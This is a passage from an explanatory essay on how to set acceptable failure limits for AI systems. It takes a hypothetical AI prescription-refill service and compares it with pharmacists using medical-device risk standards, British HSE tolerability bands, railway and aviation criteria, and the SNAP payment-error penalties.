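Some of the demand that AI be almost perfect probably rests on mistaken beliefs about how well people and machines perform. Slotkin points to illusory superiority, the tendency of most drivers to think they are better than average, which leads people to compare machines with an idealised version of themselves. In a British survey by DG Cities, *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, 92% of respondents underestimated the number of deaths and serious injuries on UK roads in 2023, and the average guess, 11,402, was less than half the official figure. Of the Germans who considered an algorithm for predicting reoffending, 61% overestimated its accuracy. A demand for near-perfect AI deserves less weight if it comes from someone who thinks people are already almost perfect.

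However, the two Swedish women had identified correlated failure, which would also worry a statistician. Risk transfer and missing accountability are good reasons for caution too, and better information about human error rates wouldn't remove them. The service can address each concern directly, with limits for vulnerable groups, a cap on the damage from a single fault and a contract that names who is liable. If it does all this and still requires the software to be ten times safer than the pharmacists, it is counting the same concerns twice, and patients remain exposed to the pharmacists' errors in the meantime. A large safety margin makes more sense when the service can't address a concern directly, for example because the supplier won't explain how it tests updates.

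Some people will prefer a human. That preference isn't evidence that the software is dangerous, but ignoring it could harm patients if they stopped requesting their medicines. The easiest solution is to let them ask for a pharmacist.

### A floor, under certain conditions

Koopman and Widen consider positive risk balance necessary but not sufficient, and want vehicles to meet six criteria together. Most of these criteria are easy to apply to the invented pharmacy.

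| Koopman and Widen's criterion | A version for the prescription software |
|---|---|
| Positive risk balance against a like-for-like baseline | Less weighted harm than pharmacists who have the same alerts |
| Minimal risk transfer, and none onto vulnerable groups | No increase in severe failures for kidney patients |
| Almost no negligent behaviour, and skill at coping with other people's mistakes | No approvals against a recorded severe allergy, and a query when a record looks wrong |
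| Conformity with the industry's safety standards | Development under medical device standards |
| No unreasonable risk from any single behaviour | A fix for each known fault where one is practicable, whatever the total |
| Attention to ethics and equity, including transparency and accountability | Published failure rates, and no blame for staff who had no real chance to intervene |

The list is demanding and includes no rule for resolving conflicts between the criteria. But it correctly includes the human comparison as one test among several.

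Comparing an AI system with human performance is sound if people would otherwise do the work, if the deployer measures harm the same way for both, and if the people have their usual tools and colleagues. The result also has to hold for the groups most at risk, and the deployer needs some limit on the damage from a fault that all copies of the system share. Under those conditions, human performance is a good minimum standard. Deploying a system that does more harm than the people it replaces needs an unusually strong justification, such as savings that demonstrably prevent greater harm elsewhere. If nobody would have done the work, human performance can't serve even as a minimum standard.

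The pharmacists' failure rate makes a poor target because it doesn't show how safe the software could reasonably become. Goodall, citing the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, points to radiation protection as a better model. In that field, those responsible must justify an exposure and try to optimise it, and each individual has a dose limit. Similarly, the pharmacy could require less total harm from the software than its pharmacists cause, keep reducing failures after that, and cap the risk to any one group of patients.

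The hypothetical software scores well below the floor if it fully replaces the pharmacists. If pharmacists keep handling kidney patients' requests, it scores about 1,200 points a year above the floor, but two additional severe failures would bring it back below.

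## How medical device makers judge remaining risk acceptable

Medical device makers weigh the harm that remains against the good the device does. A pacemaker's maker, for example, can't base a failure limit on human performance, because no person does a pacemaker's job. Most device makers follow ISO 14971, an international risk management standard first published in 2000, which also covers software that is itself a medical device. The supplier of the hypothetical prescription software would probably use it. The International Organization for Standardization confirmed the current edition, ISO (2019), in March 2025.

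The standard sets no acceptable level of risk. AAMI's *Medical devices—Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), the identical American edition, requires manufacturers to set their own objective criteria. According to its introduction, patients, doctors, companies and governments can value the same risk differently. A single limit would also make little sense for both a thermometer and an implanted defibrillator. But this freedom lets a company with a risky product write lenient criteria. In the EU, the main check is the notified body, an independent organisation that assesses higher-risk devices before sale. Notified bodies often examine a company's criteria first and with particular care, according to the Johner Institute, a German consultancy for device makers.

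### Policy and plan

Top management must first write a policy for setting criteria for acceptable risk across the company's products. ISO's *Medical devices* (2020), also known as ISO/TR 24971, is the official guidance on applying the standard. It recommends basing this policy on factors including regulations, the state of the art and the known concerns of those affected. One sample policy from the Johner Institute forbids any device that could cause a death, though the institute warns that this could keep some products off the market. This policy would rule out the prescription software, and it would also rule out the pharmacists if it were applied to them.

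The company then turns the policy into specific criteria in a plan for each device. It should write these criteria before it assesses any risks, so that the results can't influence them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends the same order in its 2023 guidance on device software. The plan must also specify how the company will judge all the remaining risks together, which may involve different criteria from those for individual risks.

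### From hazard to harm

Analysts next describe the device's intended use and the misuse they can reasonably foresee, such as a busy pharmacy using repeat-prescription software for first prescriptions. They then list the hazards and the situations in which people would be exposed to them. Some of these situations arise when a device works as designed. ISO's guidance gives the example of a defibrillator, which delivers an electric shock in normal operation. An AI model can likewise run without bugs and still approve a dangerous refill, so a search for malfunctions alone would miss many of its failures.

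To estimate each risk, analysts split the probability of harm into two parts:

P(harm) = P₁ × P₂

The risk of a given harm is P₁, the probability that a hazardous situation occurs, multiplied by P₂, the probability that the situation then leads to that harm. *Safety Risk Management for Medical Devices* (Elahi, 2022), a textbook by an adviser to the device maker Medtronic, uses an invented portable defibrillator as an example. The chance that a failed battery leaves a patient without a shock (P₁) is 1 in 100,000. If that happens, the patient has an 85% chance of dying, a 10% chance of permanent injury and a 5% chance of a lesser injury that needs treatment (the P₂ for each harm). The risk of death from battery failure is therefore 0.00001 × 0.85, or 8.5 in a million.

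P₁ for severe harm is the severe failure rate, which is 2 in 10,000 for the prescription software and 5 in 100,000 for the pharmacists. If every severe failure caused severe harm, P₂ would be 1 and these rates would also be the probabilities of severe harm. If patients or their doctors noticed nine out of ten such mistakes in time, P₂ would be 0.1, and the software would severely harm 4 patients a year instead of 40. A supplier should have good evidence before it claims the lower P₂.

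### Why software failure counted as certain

For years, many device makers didn't estimate how often software would fail. The 2006 edition of IEC 62304, the standard for developing medical software, required them to assume a 100% probability that it would malfunction, as the Johner Institute recounts. Engineers had no agreed statistical method for estimating the actual probability. BSI's *Guidance on the application of ISO 14971 to medical device software* points out that software, unlike a battery, doesn't wear out and fail at a more or less random moment. A bug causes the same failure whenever a particular input triggers it. The guidance therefore recommends judging most software risks on severity alone.

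Applied literally, the assumption made almost any standalone medical software look unacceptable. A member of the committee behind the standard said the assumption was meant only for safety classification, which determines how rigorously a company must develop the software, not for deciding which risks are acceptable. IEC's *Amendment 1* (2015) revised the classification rules, and the Johner Institute reads the new text as limiting the assumption to classification. The FDA's 2023 guidance still recommends a probability of 1 when a company has to assume the worst case, and it warns against unrealistically low estimates.

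AI weakens the case for this assumption. A developer can run a model on thousands of representative requests and count its failures, which gives a usable P₁ for ordinary mistakes. For the prescription software, assuming certain failure would imply 200,000 severe failures a year, which its test results would contradict. The assumption still makes sense for failures that such a test can't measure, such as a faulty update that affects every copy at once.

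### A risk matrix for the prescription software

Most manufacturers express their criteria as a risk matrix, with probability on one axis and severity on the other. The matrix below uses the probability bands from Elahi's templates for analysing failures. The verdicts are invented, because a real supplier would have to choose its own. P₂ is set to 1, which assumes that every failure causes the harm it was graded for.

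| Probability per request | Cases a year | Minor | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 or more | 200 or more | Reduce (**pharmacists, software**) | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 20 to 200 | Acceptable | Reduce (**pharmacists, software**) | Unacceptable (**software**) |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 2 to 20 | Acceptable | Acceptable | Reduce (**pharmacists**) |
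| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 to 2 | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Below 1 in a million | Under 0.2 | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |

The pharmacists and the software are in the same cell for minor failures, and they also share a cell for moderate ones. For severe failures, the software is one row higher than the pharmacists, and its risk is not acceptable.

However, the verdict depends on the value of P₂ and the unit of risk, which are easy to overlook. If the supplier sets P₂ at 0.1, the software's severe risk drops one row, to "reduce". If the supplier instead measures risk per patient per year, someone who makes a request every month faces a 2.4 in 1,000 chance of a severe failure by the software and a 0.6 in 1,000 chance of one by the pharmacists, and both risks become unacceptable. Each set of bands applies to a particular unit, so a supplier that changes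 the unit should change the bands too.

### What is wrong with matrices

Wide bands hide large differences. The software could go from 40 severe failures a year to 199 without leaving its cell, while an improvement from 21 to 19 would change the verdict. With 19, it would be in the same cell as the pharmacists, who have 10. Many matrices have even wider bands. The Johner Institute says that the top of a band is usually a hundred times as likely as the bottom.

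A matrix can also rank risks in the wrong order, as the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). With the invented service's severity weights, a severe risk of 9 in a million per request adds up to 1,800 points of harm a year, yet it is acceptable under the matrix above. A minor risk of 1.1 in 1,000 per request adds up to only 220 points, but the supplier must reduce it.

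A third problem is that a supplier can make an unacceptable risk appear acceptable by splitting it into smaller ones. Suppose the software's 40 severe failures a year have 25 equally common causes, and the supplier gives each cause its own line in the risk file. Each line then has 1.6 failures a year, or 8 in a million requests, which is acceptable. The software still has 40 severe failures a year, so patients are no safer.

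Defenders of matrices reply that the estimates are often too rough for anything finer. If nobody knows whether a fault will occur once in 20,000 uses or once in 80,000, a broad band reflects that uncertainty better than a precise figure. Elahi adds that the results should support a decision about acceptability, not replace it. ISO 14971 also has a later step for judging all the risks together, which should catch the splitting trick. This defence is good for rare faults whose rates engineers can only guess at, but poor for failures that a supplier can count, because the matrix then discards information the supplier already has. The prescription supplier could use a matrix to decide which problems to work on first, but it should base its release decision on the actual rates.

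### Reducing risk, whatever it costs

If a risk fails the criteria, the manufacturer must try to reduce it. The FDA's guidance ranks safer design as the best method, for example software that passes every request for blood thinners to a pharmacist. Protective measures come second, such as a check that halts approvals when a patient's allergy record is missing. Warnings and training come last. The manufacturer must verify that each measure is in place and works, and check whether it creates new risks. Passing blood thinner requests to a pharmacist, for instance, could delay them over a weekend.

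ISO 14971 lets manufacturers use their own criteria to decide whether a risk needs reducing, but EU law requires them to reduce every risk as far as possible. BSI's *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices* explains that a company should keep adding controls until another one would no longer reduce the risk, or would worsen the balance of benefit and risk. The Johner Institute says that economic considerations must play no part. In the EU, a manufacturer must therefore reduce a risk further if possible, even when its risk matrix rates that risk "acceptable". Elahi's templates likewise require users to reduce even the lowest class of safety risk as far as possible.

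The main difference between the EU rule and ALARP is that ALARP lets a company stop reducing risk when the next improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth. Suppose an extra alert would cost the prescription supplier £500,000 a year and prevent one late refill. The supplier could reject the alert as too expensive under ALARP, but not under the EU rule. It could still reject the alert under the EU rule if the alert stopped so many safe refills that patients went without their medicine.

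In practice the EU rule is hard to apply. Outsourced Pharma (2020) criticized the regulations for never defining the benefit-risk ratio or explaining how a company can tell that it has reduced a risk as far as possible. A supplier could also bring cost back in indirectly by arguing that a product few pharmacies can afford will benefit few patients. Still, the rule requires a supplier that leaves out a known safeguard to show that adding it would harm patients or achieve nothing, and a reviewer can test that claim more easily than a claim about what the company can afford.

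### Weighing harm against benefit

After adding controls, the manufacturer compares each residual risk with its criteria again. If a risk still fails and further control isn't practicable, the standard lets the manufacturer accept it when a benefit-risk analysis shows that the benefits of using the device outweigh the risk. According to a draft of the ISO guidance quoted in Pharma Intelligence's *Benefit-Risk Is Front-And-Center In Latest Revision Of International Risk Management Standard*, the analysis should rest on objective evidence and generally leave out purely theoretical risks and benefits.

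The definition of benefit limits this exception. Elahi's glossary defines it as a positive effect on a person's health, on patient management or on public health. Faster refills could count, particularly if patients currently miss doses while they wait, but lower wage costs for the pharmacy wouldn't count by themselves. To justify replacing the pharmacists completely, the supplier would need evidence that faster refills outweigh the added harm calculated earlier, equivalent to about 29 severe failures a year. It would also need to show that it couldn't remove those failures, which would be difficult because sending kidney patients to a pharmacist would prevent most of them.

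A manufacturer can also compare its device with the state of the art, which means generally accepted good practice, not necessarily the most advanced technology. Elahi argues that a device is acceptable if it offers the same benefit as the state of the art at equal or lower risk. A drug that treats the same disease could also set the standard. In one of Elahi's examples, an established device has caused five permanent injuries in 10,000 patient-years of use, so the limit for a new device of the same type is 0.05% per patient-year.

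For repeat prescriptions, accepted good practice is to have a pharmacist handle them. Judging an AI against good practice therefore means comparing it with a human baseline, with the weaknesses that baseline has, even in a system that was not designed around one.

### All the risks together

A device can pass on every individual risk and still be too dangerous, so the manufacturer must also judge its overall residual risk. Some companies count how many risks fall in each cell of a matrix and ask experts whether the picture looks acceptable. Others argue that their device is safer than a similar one already on sale. Elahi prefers to combine the probabilities for each class of harm and compare the totals with numerical limits. For the invented defibrillator, the limits come from a survey of published data on similar devices:

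| Severity | Overall residual risk, per million | Limit, per million |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal | 60.4 | 61 |
| Critical | 7.4 | 98 |
| Major | 126 | 230 |
| Minor | 1,010 | 7,500 |
| Negligible | 1.1 | 10,000 |

This avoids the splitting problem, because 25 small risks add up to the same total as one large one. But the fatal risk is only 1% below its limit, and most of the estimates behind it are round powers of ten. If one fault that Elahi puts at 1 in a million were instead 1 in 100,000, the total would rise to about 68 and the device would no longer pass. An analyst who uses exact limits should also test how wrong the inputs could be, and require a margin large enough to cover that error.

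If the overall risk is acceptable, the manufacturer must tell users about the significant risks that remain. These disclosures are often not very useful. Elahi cites the warnings for a common cholesterol drug, which list side effects such as muscle pain but not their probabilities, though a patient would surely treat a 99% chance differently from a 0.01% chance. The buyer of the prescription software should therefore ask for a failure rate in each severity class. The manufacturer then checks whether it has carried out its plan, and must keep collecting safety information after release.

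### New guidance for machine learning

On 17 June 2026, ISO (2026) published ISO/TS 24971-2, which explains how to apply ISO 14971 to medical devices that use machine learning. It adds no requirements to the standard, according to its final draft (ISO, 2026). It covers problems that older guidance barely touched, including, according to BSI, bias, model drift (a decline in performance as conditions change), retraining and autonomy.

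The final draft separates two kinds of criteria. Risk criteria limit the harm to patients, for example to fewer than 1 severe case in 10,000 requests. Acceptance criteria state what the finished device must achieve in testing, such as stopping at least 99% of the dangerous refills in a test set. Developers should set the acceptance criteria while they are still working out the concept, so that test results can't influence them. They also have to keep the test data separate from the training data.

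A company needs both kinds, and they have to be consistent with each other. Suppose 1 request in 100 is dangerous enough to cause severe harm. Software that stops 99% of those will wrongly approve 1 in 10,000 of all requests, which is the limit in the example. If dangerous requests are twice as common at one pharmacy, the same software will still pass the test, but it will wrongly approve 2 in 10,000 requests there and exceed the risk limit.

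The draft also recommends that the team include people who know how users interact with the device and how clinicians will work with it, as well as people who understand machine learning. That seems wise, since a data scientist may not realise that a missing kidney test is more dangerous than a misspelt name.

The largest gap in ISO (2026) is that it excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI. It would not cover a product built on the model that reviewed NHS medication records for Normand and colleagues, or the prescription software if that used a language model. ISO 14971 would still apply to either as a medical device, but the supplier would have to work out on its own how to handle problems such as a model giving different answers to the same request.

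### Goals fixed before the trial

The AI system IDx-DR was an early test of this approach. It examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness, and decides without a doctor whether a patient needs a specialist. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff et al., 2018) tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten American clinics. An independent reading centre supplied the correct answers from more detailed images.

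The researchers had decided in advance that the system must detect more than 85% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly clear more than 82.5% of the others. It achieved 87.2% and 90.7%, and the FDA authorised it in April 2018.

However, the 95% confidence interval for detection ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true rate could have been below the 85% goal. A goal is much stricter if the whole interval must exceed it than if only the measured rate must, so a supplier should specify which it means before the trial. The system also missed about one in eight patients with the disease. Whether that is acceptable depends on P₂, the chance that a missed patient loses sight before the next screening, which the goals didn't cover.

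The right balance between missed disease and false alarms depends on the device's job. In January 2024 the FDA authorised DermaSensor, a handheld device for primary care doctors to use on suspicious skin lesions. In its main trial it flagged 95.5% of skin cancers but cleared only 20.7% of harmless lesions, far short of the retinopathy trial's second goal. But a doctor who uses it already has reason to worry, and a false alarm usually leads to a referral or a biopsy, while a missed melanoma could spread.

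The FDA has no general pass mark for AI devices. Under its 2023 software guidance, which isn't binding, companies should submit test protocols with the expected and observed results and a pass or fail decision for each test. They should also list known faults they haven't fixed and assess how each affects safety. For software that will change after release, a company can seek advance approval for a plan of changes, and the FDA can set performance requirements for the new versions. These steps make it harder to change a target after a trial, but the company still has to propose the target and persuade the FDA that it is high enough.

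### What a hospital still has to decide

ISO 14971 doesn't cover the decision to use a device in a particular clinical procedure. AAMI's edition explains that this decision means weighing the remaining risks against the procedure's expected benefits, and that some such decisions need a practitioner who knows the patient's health or opinion. Following the standard perfectly therefore doesn't show that a manufacturer's product suits a particular hospital.

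The mix of patients alone can change the severe failure rate. In the earlier example, kidney patients made 2% of the requests and had a severe failure rate of 0.75%, compared with 0.005% for everyone else. At a hospital where kidney patients make 10% of the requests, the same software would cause about 159 severe failures in 200,000 requests instead of 40. The rate would rise from 2 in 10,000 to about 8 in 10,000, but both rates fall in the same band of the matrix, so the supplier's judgment wouldn't change. The hospital can only find the difference by asking for each group's rate and applying it to its own patients.

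The hospital should also ask what the supplier assumed about how the software would be used. If the supplier used a P₂ of 0.1 because it expected a pharmacist to check each approval, the estimate no longer applies if the hospital plans to use the software without that check. A hospital with a weekend pharmacist can pass difficult requests to a person with little harm to patients, but a hospital without one might leave patients waiting until Monday. Each hospital therefore needs its own limit for severe failures, and the standard allows it to use the same process to set one.

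## Limits that do not depend on human performance

A hospital can set a limit on severe failures without starting from its pharmacists' performance. Nuclear power, railways and aviation have limits based on other things, such as the ordinary risks of life or the safety of older equipment. Most of these limits cap the chance of a death in a year or of a disaster in an hour, so the hospital would have to convert them to a limit per prescription.

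### Britain's tolerability bands

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, sorts risks into three bands. For the risk of death to one person in one year, HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* gives these boundaries:

| Band | Annual risk of death | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Reduce the risk or stop, whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to continue |
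| Tolerable | Between the other two bands | Reduce the risk until it is ALARP, and review it periodically |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Keep to good practice, and take any further measure that is reasonably practicable |

HSE justified these figures in a 1992 document on nuclear power, now available from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). A risk of 1 in 1,000 a year was about the most that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted, although fishermen, divers and helicopter pilots faced more. HSE decided that any one large plant should expose a member of the public to at most a tenth of that risk, or 1 in 10,000 a year, which happened to equal the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. The lowest boundary, 1 in a million, is roughly the risk of a fatal electric shock at home, and people don't change their behaviour because of that risk.

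The limits are therefore based on risks that people already tolerate. Roofers may have accepted their risk because they needed the work, so their acceptance is an unreliable guide to what anyone should have to accept. HSE also considered what industry could achieve. An inquiry into a planned reactor at Hinkley Point proposed a limit of 1 in 100,000 for the public. HSE adopted this as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, which could broadly meet it, but kept 1 in 10,000 as the maximum for other large plants.

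HSE calls the figures guidelines and says the upper limits "rarely bite". Construction workers, for example, had a death rate of 1 in 21,438 in 1999/00, far below the limit for workers. Most decisions therefore depend on whether the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). In the tolerable band, HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for major chemical hazards, requires a case-specific demonstration that the risk is ALARP, with more detail for higher risks.

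The bands are harder to manipulate than a company's own risk matrix. Van Veen (2014) points out in *Is it safe enough?* that railway engineers who combine such a matrix with ALARP choose the values on its margins themselves.

### Two rules from the railways

French railways use a rule called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "overall at least as good"), which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one. The limit is whatever level of safety the existing system achieved over the same exposure, such as a million passenger journeys. Because the comparison is overall, a railway can transfer risk by adding one hazard if it removes a larger one elsewhere.

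*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) lists GAMAB alongside positive risk balance as a way to judge self-driving cars. For the first version of the prescription software, the two criteria are much alike because the existing system is the pharmacists. They differ once the service replaces one version with another. If the first version had 5 severe failures a year, GAMAB would not allow 6 in the second, even though the pharmacists had 10. This would prevent the gradual decline that repeated non-inferiority margins can cause.

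The other rule, minimum endogenous mortality (MEM), comes from Germany and does produce a number. The 1999 edition of the European railway standard EN 50126 explains the calculation. It starts with the age group that has the lowest death rate, children aged 5 to 15, and puts that rate at 2 in 10,000 a year. New technology should not add noticeably to it. The rule assumes that each person faces the risks of about 20 technical systems and divides the rate equally among them:

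(2 / 10,000) / 20 = 1 / 100,000

Each system may therefore cause at most one death a year per 100,000 people who use it. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (Cieslik, Expósito Jiménez et al., 2023) includes MEM and GAMAB among the criteria widely used in other sectors. MEM is appealing because it rests on the death rate of children, which no company can influence. But the figure of 20 systems is only a round assumption, and assuming 40 would make the limit twice as strict.

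### One in a billion flight hours

American and European regulators set the aviation limit and apply it to each catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems. Such a failure would kill many people, usually by destroying the aircraft.

The regulators' guidance derives the figure from past accidents. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. The regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed that an aircraft could fail catastrophically in about 100 different ways and allowed each a hundredth of that rate, or one failure per billion hours. An aircraft that only just met the limit for all 100 would therefore have a catastrophic failure every 10 million hours.

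Levy and Perl write that nobody has attributed a commercial crash to a failure in software certified under aviation's main software standard. That record excludes crashes in which the software followed a dangerous specification. Two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to a faulty sensor, as its specification required. A limit on each known type of failure offers little protection against one that the designers misjudged.

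Britain's nuclear regulators were more sceptical of software. The 1992 document put the lowest failure probability that anyone could justifiably claim for a reactor's safety software at about 1 in 10,000 each time the reactor needed it. Designers had to back up the software with a simpler, hardwired shutdown system. Similarly, the prescription service could add a fixed rule that blocks any drug on a patient's allergy list, regardless of the AI's output.

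### From annual risk to failures per request

The invented service can convert HSE's limit for the public into a limit on severe failures as follows:

1. The service may expose a patient to a risk of death of at most 1 in 10,000 a year.
2. A patient who sends a request every month sends 12 a year, so the risk of death per request must be at most 1 in 120,000.
3. Suppose one severe failure in ten is fatal (another invented figure). The service can then allow ten severe failures for every death, or 1 in 12,000 requests.
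4. As a percentage, this is 0.0083% of requests, or about 17 severe failures in 200,000.

In general, the limit per request is:

f = R / (n × d)

R is the highest acceptable annual risk of death, n is the number of requests a patient makes each year, and d is the share of severe failures that are fatal. The other annual limits convert in the same way:

| Limit or system | Annual risk of death for a monthly user | Severe failures per request | Severe failures per year |
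|---|---|---|---|
| Unreviewed software | 1 in 4,200 | 0.02% | 40 |
| **HSE, maximum for the public** | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0083% | 17 |
| Pharmacists | 1 in 17,000 | 0.005% | 10 |
| **MEM, and HSE's benchmark for new nuclear stations** | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00083% | 1.7 |
| **HSE, broadly acceptable** | 1 in a million | 0.000083% | 0.17 |

The software exceeds HSE's maximum, while the pharmacists are in the tolerable band. Aviation's limit is much stricter than any of these. If one request counted as one flight hour, the service would be allowed one severe failure every 5,000 years.

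Because the pharmacists are in the tolerable band, ALARP applies to them. Suppose a new alert would prevent one of their severe failures a year, and therefore 0.1 deaths. At the US Department of Transportation's $14.2 million per statistical life, that is worth $1.42 million a year. If the service treated a cost as grossly disproportionate once it exceeded three times the benefit, it would have to buy the alert if it cost up to about $4.3 million a year. That limit would be higher if the service also counted the strokes and bleeds that patients survive.

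The result depends heavily on d. If every severe failure were fatal, HSE's maximum would allow only 1.7 severe failures a year, and both the software and the pharmacists would exceed it. If one in a hundred were fatal, the maximum would be 167, and the software would easily meet the limit. The software would also meet it if patients sent one request every three months, so a service should calculate the limit for its most frequent users. The service also needs evidence for d.

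HSE's limit applies to each person's risk, so a low average doesn't make up for a high risk to one group. In the earlier example, kidney patients had a severe failure rate of 0.75% with the software. Everyone else would be within HSE's limit, but a kidney patient who sends a request every month would have a 1 in 111 chance of dying from a failure each year, 90 times the maximum.

HSE designed this limit for people who have a risk imposed on them, such as those living near a chemical plant. Patients get a direct benefit from their medicine and may reasonably accept more risk. The limit also covers only deaths, so the service would need a separate one for disabling strokes.

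HSE has a separate criterion for accidents that kill many people at once. The chance of an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site should be at most 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from a cluster of industrial sites at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the figure may not suit other kinds of risk, but the prescription service could set the same form of limit for faulty updates, using a much lower threshold for the number of deaths.

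### When a fixed limit is stricter than a human baseline

HSE's maximum is looser than the pharmacists' record. Software with 15 severe failures a year would pass, although it would severely harm 50% more patients than the pharmacists do. MEM is stricter than the pharmacists' record, and the hypothetical second product from earlier would fail it with only 5 severe failures a year.

A fixed limit is stricter than the human baseline when R / (n × d) is below the human failure rate. This tends to happen if people do the task badly or if the same person faces the risk often. The limit is looser if people are very good at the task or their mistakes are rarely fatal. In driving, the 1992 document put the average person's annual risk of dying in traffic at 1 in 10,000, the same as HSE's maximum for the public. A self-driving car that halved this risk would satisfy HSE's limit, but its risk would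 still be five times the MEM limit.

If the fixed limit is looser than the human baseline, the service should apply both, or its patients will lose safety they already have. The decision is harder when the limit is stricter, because rejecting software that fails less often than the pharmacists but still exceeds the limit leaves patients with pharmacists who exceed it by even more. It makes more sense to apply the limit to the whole service, use the better option for now, and keep reducing failures until the service meets the limit.

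### A legal limit on food-aid errors

Lawmakers also set limits on error rates where the harm is mainly financial. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps low-income Americans buy food. State agencies decide who receives benefits and how much, while the federal government has historically paid for the benefits. Auditors re-examine a random sample of cases to estimate each state's payment error rate, which is overpayments plus underpayments as a share of all benefits issued (Chohlas-Wood, *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, 2026). For fiscal year 2026, they generally ignore errors of $58 or less (USDA, *Quality Control (QC) Error Tolerance Threshold for Fiscal Year (FY) 2026*, 2025).

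Under U.S. Congress' *Public Law 119–21* (2025), states with high error rates will have to pay part of the cost of benefits from October 2027:

| Payment error rate | State's share of benefit costs |
|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% |
| 6% to just under 8% | 5% |
| 8% to just under 10% | 10% |
| 10% or more | 15% |

For the first year, states can choose to use their error rate from fiscal 2025 or 2026. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026) reported a national rate of 10.62% for 2025. Lieb (2026) reported in *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates* that nine states had rates low enough to owe nothing in the first year.

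An older penalty remains in force. Under U.S. Congress' *Food and Nutrition Act of 2008* (2008), a state becomes liable if, for at least two years running, there is a 95% probability that its error rate exceeds 105% of the national rate. That limit loosens when the national rate rises. The new 6% threshold is fixed, but unlike the older rule, it makes no allowance for chance.

That omission is costly. A state that issues $1 billion in benefits will owe nothing if its measured error rate is 5.9% and $50 million if it is 6%. *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance* (Bauer and Schanzenbach, 2026) points out that a state measured at 8.5% can't be reliably distinguished from one at 7.1%, but owes twice the share.

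The law also creates some strange incentives. The District of Columbia and the six worst-performing states get a delay because their error rates are 13.33% or more, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP, 2026). Corinth (2026), in *State Incentives and Caseload Responses to SNAP Cost Sharing*, shows that a state can lower its error rate more by slightly overpaying a household than by paying it correctly. A $50 overpayment is too small to count as an error, but it increases total benefits, the denominator of the error rate. A prescription supplier could similarly enlarge its denominator by counting each medicine as a separate request. A buyer who writes a limit into a contract should therefore define the denominator and state how the limit allows for chance.

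The penalties could still change. On 3 December 2026, groups representing governors, counties and cities asked Congress to delay them, according to the National Governors Association's *NGA Letter on SNAP Payment Error Rate Penalties* (2026). Turman (2026), in *States Are Working to Reduce SNAP Payment Errors*, argued against a delay because it would let states with high error rates keep passing the cost to federal taxpayers.

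States may use AI to get under the threshold. Chohlas-Wood simulated reviews of cases before payment and found that choosing cases by statistical risk alone cost about seven times as much as using statistical risk and also having AI flag possible errors. However, the simulation assumed that the AI would flag 80% of the errors visible in the files, and nobody has yet shown that a real system can.

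### Should a public authority set the limit?

Levy and Perl propose that a public authority set the acceptable failure probability, δ, before an AI system is tested. The authority would then be setting a limit for AI, as Congress did for SNAP. Levy and Perl compare δ to a speed limit, through which society implicitly accepts some accidents in exchange for mobility.

One worked example applies aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours to an automatic emergency brake. Engineers divide the limit among conditions such as glare, scratched lenses and sensor noise. For each condition, they multiply how often it occurs by how often the system fails in it, and the sum of these products must not exceed the limit.

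The budget avoids the splitting trick that can defeat a risk matrix, but it allows risk transfer because it is an average. Suppose the prescription software has a budget of 0.0083% for severe failures, and failures among patients without kidney disease account for 0.005%. Failures among kidney patients could make up the remaining 0.0033%. Because these patients make only 2% of requests, their failure rate could be 0.17%, 20 times the limit that protects each individual. An authority would need to set limits for vulnerable groups as well.

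The example also mixes units, because the limit is per hour but the proposed test measures failures per altered image. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour, so one failure in a billion images could mean one in about 9,000 hours. Not every misread image would stop the brake from working, but someone has to establish how many would before comparing the result with δ. A separate problem is whether any test could demonstrate a rate that low.

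Levy and Perl acknowledge a more basic objection. Aviation regulators had decades of accidents to learn from, but AI in areas such as emergency response and acute triage has no accident record from which to derive a limit, and the public has not agreed on one. They want public deliberation to produce that agreement. The objection is weaker for repeat prescriptions, because pharmacists have made these decisions for years and a service can measure their failures. HSE proposed figures without waiting for full agreement, explained the comparisons behind them and adopted a stricter benchmark for new reactors after a public inquiry.

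The other main objection, that AI tasks are too varied for a single limit, is convincing if the limit is a failure rate. A rate of 0.0083% might be right for severe prescription failures but far too strict for spelling mistakes in a clinic's letters. An authority could instead limit the annual risk of death or serious injury, as HSE does for death, and leave each deployer to convert that limit into a failure rate using its own values of n and d. The authority would then need only a few numbers, and outsiders could check each conversion. This wouldn't work for an unfair exam grade or a wrongly refused loan, which have no agreed equivalent in deaths or injuries. For those, someone would have to set a limit for each task, as Congress did for food aid.

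## Counting what human review removes

Whichever limit the invented service chooses, it applies to the failures that reach patients. If a pharmacist checks the software's decisions before they take effect, the service should judge the software and the pharmacist together. What remains depends on the catch rate, which is the share of the software's failures that reviewers notice and correct:

remaining rate = software rate × (1 − catch rate)

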